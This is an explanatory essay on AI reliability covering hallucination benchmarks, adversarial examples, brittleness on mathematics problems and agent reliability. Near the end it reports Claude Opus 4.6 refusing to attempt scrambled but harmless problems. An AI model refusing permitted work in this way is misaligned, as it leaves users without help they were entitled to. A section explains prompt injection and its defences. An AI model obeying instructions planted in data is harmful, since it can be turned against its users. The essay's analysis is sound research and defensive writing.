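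All these guarantees hold only "in the limit", which is a problem for anyone who has to approve a system on a particular date. The player in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game eventually stops making errors, but gets no signal when this happens. The two also prove that if the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for the errors to stop, whichever candidate is the true one.

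### What a safety engineer can conclude

These theorems show that no system can answer every question on any subject without ever being wrong. The halting problem alone is enough to prove this, so a supplier who promises such a system is mistaken. Narrower requirements can still be achievable. If a pump controller accepts only 10,000 combinations of drug, weight and flow rate, engineers can list the right answer for each one and check the controller against the whole list, whether or not it contains a neural network.

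Xu and colleagues go much further. They call it a "direct corollary" that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. They exempt systems with such aids because the aids supply information about the truth that the training examples don't. The recommendation may well be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Autopilot software is also a computable function, so there is some ground truth that it would get wrong too. The case for human control or a knowledge base has to rest on how often the model errs at its intended job and how serious those errors are.

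The theorems are more useful as a guide to what a specification should contain. Besides a maximum error rate, which a system could meet by always abstaining, the specification needs a minimum share of cases that the system must answer and a procedure for the cases it declines. It should also state which kinds of questions the figures apply to, since an error rate measured at one hospital may not hold at another with different patients. Engineers should keep every confirmed wrong answer, labelled as wrong, because in Kalavasis and Karbasi's results, tasks that were impossible with any number of correct examples alone became possible with labelled errors.

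## Whether hallucination falls when developers aim at it

A specification that limits wrong answers and requires a model to answer a minimum share of questions is useful only if someone can measure both. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both on factual questions, and its results since November 2025 show how much the leading models have changed.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built to penalise the guessing that most benchmarks reward. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model has to answer from memory, without searching. A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The net score is the total as a percentage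 of the number of questions.

### A rate that is easy to misread

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which sounds like the share of questions a model gets wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, takes it that way and reports that this Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

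wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.) The 57% is almost five times the share of wrong answers across all questions, because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

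The hallucination rate can rise while a model improves. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a rate of 48% and a net score of 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus when the benchmark launched. Together these imply that it answered about 36% of the questions correctly and 31% wrongly. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate but gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate on the current version, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion weights. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with about a billion weights.

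### What changed in Google's models

For each of five models, the table divides all the questions into those the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. Most of the figures for wrong and declined questions are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, rate or net score.

| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
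| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 4% | 95–98% |

When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it took first place on a new AI reliability benchmark, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 percentage points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader. But it hardly ever declined to answer, so its hallucination rate was 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowered the rate to about 50% by declining many of the questions that the older model would have got wrong. Artificial Analysis lists nearly the same accuracy for both, 56% for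 Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, both have hallucination rates of about 4%. Voss reports that Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy is at least 45%. Its accuracy can't be above 66%, because its net score would then be above 64 and place it among the top three results, which all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings. The same reasoning limits Argon to about 66%. Carbon therefore answers only about one or two questions in a hundred wrongly, but it leaves at least a third without a full answer, compared with about a tenth for Fable 5.2.

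The benchmark changed between Gemini 3.1 and these results. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis dropped 600 questions that it had published, along with "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. It warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions.

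Removing questions that a model answered correctly affects its accuracy more than its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 3,000 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,500 wrong and declines 1,500. If the testers remove 2,000 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 50% to 25% and its net score from 25 to −12.5, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. The new and corrected questions could shift the rate. So could the new grading model that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August, although it moved most models by less than a point on the company's overall index. These changes seem unlikely to explain a fall from 50% to 4%.

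Comparing scores across the two versions understates the growth in knowledge, because most models score lower on version 1.1. Even so, Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% on version 1.1 is far above the 57% that Artificial Analysis recorded for GPT-5.5, at one time the most accurate model on version 1. Anthropic's latest model gives fewer wrong answers mainly because it answers more questions correctly, while Google's models made their largest gains by declining to answer more often.

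Google has given only hints about how it reduced hallucinations. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated site's check of Google's launch claims, tested Google's wording about hedging with 20 prompts but did not rank models on the result. In January 2026 Dawn Bloxwich, director of responsible development at Google DeepMind, called hallucinations an "unintended byproduct" of models' creativity, which addresses their cause but not the remedy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement on Artificial Analysis' overall index to "lower hallucinations" but does not explain what Google changed in training.

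Even without those details, the scores count against the stronger forms of the view that the flaws are built in. Mohsin and colleagues' thesis suggested that errors on rare facts would level off well above zero even when developers worked to reduce them, but Carbon's wrong answers on a benchmark of difficult questions have fallen to about 2% or less. Kalai and colleagues' theory fits the results better, since it predicts that a model can avoid most false answers by declining the questions it can't answer. The critics are still right that the model lacks the knowledge, since it has only started declining questions it used to guess at.

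Progress on short questions may not carry over to other work. The Decoder ran a small, informal fact-checking test on Gemini 3.1 Pro just after the model's hallucination rate had fallen sharply. The model verified only about a quarter of the statements, which was fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had verified and far worse than the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

### What abstention costs

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of *L* points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*L* per hundred questions, while Carbon scores at least 45 − 2.3*L* and at most about 66 − 1.4*L*. Carbon scores higher when the penalty is above about 3.5 points, even if its accuracy is only 45%, and Fable 5.2 scores higher when the penalty is below about 1.2 points, even if Carbon's accuracy is 66%. Between those penalties, the result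 depends on Carbon's exact accuracy.

With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29, which is worse than a program that declined every question. Carbon would score at least 24. Fable 5.2 might do better if it were told the penalty and declined more often as a result, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment did to some extent. With a penalty of 3, both models would score well above zero, whereas all four models in that experiment scored below zero without the consistency check. The questions were different, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

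Developers now have more reason to care about such scores. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis' overall index partly does so. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of that index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. By late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Carbon first both on this part of the index and overall. The law may add pressure too. According to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful falsehoods in its AI-written search summaries, because it considered them the company's "own statement".

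It is less clear that customers want a model that declines so often. Google was offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so their scores show what developers can build, not whether the public will accept it. The prediction that abstention would make the product fail therefore remains largely untested. The benchmark also exaggerates how often Carbon would frustrate an ordinary user, because its questions are harder than those most people usually ask a chatbot.

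An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. At the launch in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### When the facts are available

A model that can search can look up what it doesn't remember instead of guessing or declining to answer. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, on 4,326 searches. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, to 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

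SimpleQA also has exactly 4,326 questions, so Oumi probably used those instead of searches typed by the public. If so, its results can be roughly compared with those of Kalai and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro got 28% wrong in their experiment without search or the consistency check, while a Gemini 3 system with search got about 9% wrong in Oumi's test. The two tests may have used different versions of the model and different graders, but a gap this large suggests that search prevents many errors.

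An error rate of 9% is still serious for a product used as widely as Google Search. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that people should worry less about the accuracy rate than about the scale. Searching also helps a model only if it knows what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol). A model that doesn't know the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

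A model summarising a supplied document has everything it needs without searching, so neither rare facts nor a failed search can explain an invented statement. Yet Voss reports that hallucination rates on a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara were 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2026. These rates are for summaries and can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience rates. Abstaining helps little here, because the model has no obvious reason to decline and has to avoid adding anything that isn't in the document as it writes.

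Long answers give a model more opportunities to make false claims. Even if each claim is 99% likely to be right, an answer with 30 independent claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. Further training reduced such errors in the small Qwen models but didn't eliminate them, and readers may not notice those that remain. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a review, priced at about AU$440,000, that contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

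Voss cites October 2026 research by the marketing firm First Page Sage, which found that AI platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less. But on the three lowest-ranked platforms, the error rate for citations was higher than the overall hallucination rate, so a citation was not a good reason to trust an answer.

### Legal research

Legal research combines all of these difficulties, since a lawyer needs long answers that are based on real documents and cite them accurately. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial research tools that retrieved legal documents before answering, and found errors in 17% to 33% of the answers. The tools and their models have changed since, so these figures are out of date, but they show that access to the right documents was not enough to prevent errors.

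Evidence from actual use is more recent and harder to interpret. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The increase doesn't mean that the models got worse, because more lawyers now use them, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no such errors, so the tracker can't provide an error rate. It does show that improvements in the best models haven't ended the problem in practice, where people also use older and cheaper models and don't always check the results.

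Newer tests come closer to a lawyer's work. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, have built one from 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. The testers compare each document the model writes with the sources it received, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is much harsher than subtracting a point for a wrong answer, but it suits legal work better because a lawyer usually has to read a case to notice that the model has misstated what the court decided.

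## Why small changes in the input can break large models

Researchers have studied brittleness closely in image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "deer" and "truck". A computer stores a picture as numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each point. Changing many of those numbers very slightly, in a carefully chosen combination, can make the classifier label a deer as a truck with high confidence, even though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

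*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples arise because the classifier responds to something real that people don't notice. In many earlier explanations, they were accidents caused by the vast number of possible pictures or by chance patterns in the training data.

### Patterns that people don't notice

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, adjusted so that its average over all pictures is 0. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that on average

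*y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every picture in the most damaging way allowed. If the classes are cats and frogs, furriness is probably robust, because no faint change to the pixels makes a frog furry. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats may be just as useful, but it is non-robust because an adversary can add it to a photograph of a frog.

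Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any feature that helps, including non-robust features, which small changes to the input can alter. The usual remedy is adversarial training. For each training picture, the algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the changed picture correctly. This discourages the classifier from relying on non-robust features.

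To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures without changing the training method. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they took another picture at random, altered it until an adversarially trained network responded to it internally as it did to the original, and gave it the original's label. Anything that network ignored still came from the random picture, so it was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

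| How the classifier was trained | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to size 0.25 | Changes up to size 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust features only | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The table gives the accuracy of each classifier on CIFAR-10's test pictures. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, would move each colour value by only about 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changes of this size reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero, but the classifier trained on the robust features still got about a fifth of the pictures right. The same training method therefore produces a more robust classifier when the pictures contain fewer fragile patterns to learn,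 though still a much less robust one than adversarial training produces.

### Learning from wrong labels

In the other, better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to every training picture so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. In one version they picked the wrong class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which, for example, every deer became a "dog" and every dog a "frog". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

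The model got 63.3% right with random wrong labels and 43.7% with the fixed rule; guessing would get 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

A person who learned from the fixed-rule set would call every deer a dog and score zero on the test. The classifier had never seen a recognisable dog labelled "dog". The pictures with that label were photographs of deer, and their only information about dogs was the faint change that Ilyas and colleagues had added. The classifier still learned to recognise many real dogs. Changes that merely exploited quirks of the network that produced them could not have taught a different network anything about dogs. When the researchers made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which doesn't rely on such patterns, accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with the fixed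 rule.

This also explains why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. If a system relies on several classifiers voting to make it dependable, an adversary can cause them to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

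### Some of them are bugs

In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A classifier trained on them with wrong labels, as in the earlier experiment, learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so they really are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that this cause is enough for the problem to persist until training discourages models from using those features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

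Gabriel Goh objected that some visible information might have leaked into the randomly mislabelled pictures, and found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, because there the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose, because a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one can meet it. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but reply that a classifier trained on such mixtures would have failed their test.

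*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns in data, are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of pictures from them alone. If the paper is right, they are more like shortcuts for one kind of training than real properties of the objects pictured. Either way, the weakness comes from rewarding accuracy alone on data that contain these patterns. It is inherent to that combination, but developers can change the reward.

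### What robustness costs

The change may make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. In the table above, adversarial training lowered that accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some tasks such a loss is unavoidable, however much data the developers have.

The paper's example has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One alone is almost useless for predicting the label. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its average is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The sign of this mean therefore works as a single excellent feature, and a classifier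 that uses it is right 99.9% of the time.

If an adversary can shift every number by up to 0.06, the strong feature barely changes, but the mean of the weak features moves from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier that relies on that mean is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary.

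With these features, no classifier can be highly accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. Without an adversary, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and in those cases the weak ones are nearly always right. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those conflicts. An adversary who reverses the weak features creates the same kind of conflict in 95% of cases, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts and gets at most 19% of all cases right. In general, if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most 19δ.

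Tsipras and colleagues built this task so that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, but real tasks may not force this trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. People recognise animals without being fooled by invisible changes, which suggests that classifying photographs is closer to this second task. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machines on some image tests.

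Results on real pictures suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness can shrink. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lets an adversary change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists entries from the leaderboard, including two networks of the same size and design. The 2021 network got 87.5% of unaltered pictures right and 63.4% under attack. The 2023 network got 93.7% and 63.9%, so it gained about six points of ordinary accuracy without losing robustness.

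Robustness has improved more slowly. A 2020 model already reached 65.9% accuracy under attack. The top model on the leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* list omits that model and puts the best of the others at 71.1%, so the record is somewhat higher. After more than a decade of research, the best classifiers still fail under attack on roughly a quarter of these small pictures.

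More data and computation help, up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robust accuracy rose with the size of the model and its training set, but was projected to level off near 90%, well above the best results so far. Part of the remaining shortfall arises because some of the altered pictures fool people as well. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that more computation at the time of answering also helps, and helps more if the underlying model has already been trained to be robust. But all of these scores depend on which changes the test allows. The first paper also cites work in which shifting a picture's colours while keeping its brightness cut some classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

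### School mathematics with a few words changed

Language models are also sensitive to small changes in their input. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether models could still solve school mathematics problems after such changes. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from a popular test called GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. Changing the numbers affected the results more than changing the names, which had little effect.

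"GSM-Symbolic" tested models on math problems with added statements that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

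| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning, which is close to Marcus's argument about generalisation. The effect of the irrelevant statements is good evidence for this. Even showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement, generally didn't help.

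The evidence from changing names and numbers is much weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best version of the test than on its worst. Chance could explain a gap that size, because each version had only 100 questions. If the model had an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and a gap of 15 points or more between the best and worst of 50 versions would be normal. The actual standard deviation was 3.4 points. The spread does show that the model solved some versions of a problem and failed others, which a student who understood the method would rarely do. Mirzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the fall in average scores is not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

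### How newer models do

The strongest models of 2026 largely ignore irrelevant text. *QMFOL* (2026) gave models logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant rules added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.7% with no extra rules to 98.8% with 20, and GPT-5.4's fell from 98.1% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more, falling from 85.9% to 76.6%. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 13 points, compared with less than 2 at the high reasoning setting. The same model can therefore be brittle or fairly steady depending on how much computation it uses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this flaw is inherent in language models in general.

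Smaller models have improved too. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, and most handled 32 irrelevant rules. A few made no errors even with 128 rules, but a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested models on 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*, some altered much more heavily than others. The models were already old, but OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 98% of the original problems, still scored between 96% and 99% on versions with new wording, spelling mistakes, a different layout or irrelevant text. (These scores give more weight to the larger changes.) GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% with irrelevant text. Golsefid kept an inserted sentence only if another model confirmed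 that it was irrelevant, so these distractions may have been easier to ignore than Oliver's small kiwis.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points when it reasoned at length, the largest fall among the leading models tested. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics. This seems to contradict Golsefid's results, but differences between the tests might explain it. Golsefid discarded any misspelt problem whose numbers or meaning had changed. A typing error can change the right answer, for example by turning 44 kiwis into 45. The typing-error test also used only 100 questions per task. Still, the result suggests that extended reasoning, which helps a model ignore irrelevant rules, may not help it read a badly typed question.

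Stranger changes to the input hurt the leading models less than the rest. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from a hard American mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or winding the text up and down a grid, and told the models how to undo each change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for the downloadable models. Gemini solved 99% of one year's problems when the text wound from side to side, but 65% when it wound up and down. A person with pen and paper could decode either version. But nobody would write a real question this way, so these results are weak evidence about everyday use.

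The same study found that a model's own earlier work can interfere with its later work. When the researchers asked for solutions to several unrelated problems at once, every downloadable model did worse on the last problem than when given that problem alone. The leading commercial models were less affected. In the models the researchers could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. Mohsin and colleagues' result about long inputs showed only that a model must learn to keep its attention on what matters, and this study provides some evidence that these models haven't fully learned to do so.

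Golsefid also tested for the reverse of brittleness, where the response stays the same when a change in the input should alter it. All four models detected that a problem lacked a necessary number more than 90% of the time, but the three commercial models detected an impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time. In the other cases, they did the arithmetic and gave an answer. The strongest model was no better at detecting impossible premises than GPT-4o-mini.

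### Instructions and data in the same stream

The other weakness that all four of Golsefid's models shared was in handling conflicting instructions. Each became much less accurate when the text after a problem told it to do something else. This happens because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document, email or web page that the model has to read all reach it as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat words in a document as an instruction. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

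Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands separately from the data they apply to, so the database can't run data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same cure for language models. He writes that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can mark which text is data and train models to give it less authority, but he considers these measures an overlay on a technology that doesn't make the distinction itself. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

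OpenAI reached much the same conclusion two weeks later about the version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was promoting the product. OpenAI is more hopeful about reducing the risk, for which it also uses adversarial training. It trained another model to look for weaknesses in the browser agent, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that model found.

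David C puts more trust in limits outside the model. He recommends, for example, that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. A model that reads strangers' emails then can't use tools that a stranger may not use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Neither of them offers a proof, only an informed judgement about present language models. The weakness arises because these models take in instructions and data as a single stream. It isn't inherent to computers, as the databases show, and a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would be as useful, and much of the appeal of a language model is that it can follow directions wherever it finds them.

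### Bad luck and bad intentions

Tsipras and colleagues' example also shows why an engineer should treat accidental changes differently from deliberate ones of the same size. When the adversary shifted all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 in the same harmful direction, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. If each feature had instead shifted up or down by 0.06 at random, the shifts would nearly have cancelled out, moving the mean by about 0.0006, and accuracy would still be 99.9%.

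Engineers can estimate how often accidental changes will make a system fail by collecting inputs like those it will receive, including misspelt text and badly lit images, and counting the errors. The estimated failure rate holds as long as conditions stay the same. It can be nearly worthless against an adversary, who chooses the inputs and can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an adversary who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

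The RobustBench figure of about 71% is accuracy under the worst attack an adversary can make within certain limits, and a camera with no adversary near it may be far more accurate. Gemini's 98.8% was measured with irrelevant rules that nobody had chosen to mislead it in particular, so it doesn't show how well Gemini would handle rules chosen to mislead it. Which kind of score matters depends on who can influence the input. An infusion pump that takes numbers only from its own keypad mostly faces accidents, but the designers of an agent that reads the open web have to expect adversaries.

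Protecting a model against attacks can make it worse at handling harmless changes to its input. In Golikov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52% on average, far more than those of the other leading models. Most of the drop came from refusals to attempt the problems. The researchers suspect that the model's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

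## Whether larger and newer models are more dependable

Developers have improved language models mainly by making them larger and by training them further to follow instructions. Both changes raise test scores, but in a dangerous job people also need to know when the model is likely to fail. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined this in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built. The questions involved addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The researchers estimated how hard people would find each question and recorded whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or avoided answering.

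The larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a growing share of the questions they didn't get right. That share passed 60% for several models. The models also failed some easy questions while solving hard ones, so even answers to easy questions needed checking. But people who graded the answers accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as right. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that high-risk uses need "a fundamental change" in how developers design these models.

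The strongest model in the study was GPT-4, from 2023. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though examples can't show how common a fault is. The trend toward more guessing has since reversed in some models. Google's recent models decline far more factual questions than Gemini 3 Pro did, so a larger or newer model doesn't have to guess more. The uneven pattern of failures has been harder to remove.

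### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University looked for this unevenness in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds, from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

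Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines twelve measures into scores from 0 to 1. The table compares the least and most accurate agents in the tracker.

| Score | What it measures | Agent with 17% accuracy | Agent with 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Similar results, actions and costs on every run | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches success | 0.43 | 0.81 |
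| Robustness | Steady accuracy despite faults and rewording | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | Average of the three scores above | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety (reported separately) | Few and minor violations of rules | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The overall score is not a probability of success. An agent that fails a task on every run counts as perfectly consistent, because the researchers wanted to separate how often an agent fails from how it fails. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or no successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average outcome consistency among the 15 agents ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, which means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% for the most consistent.

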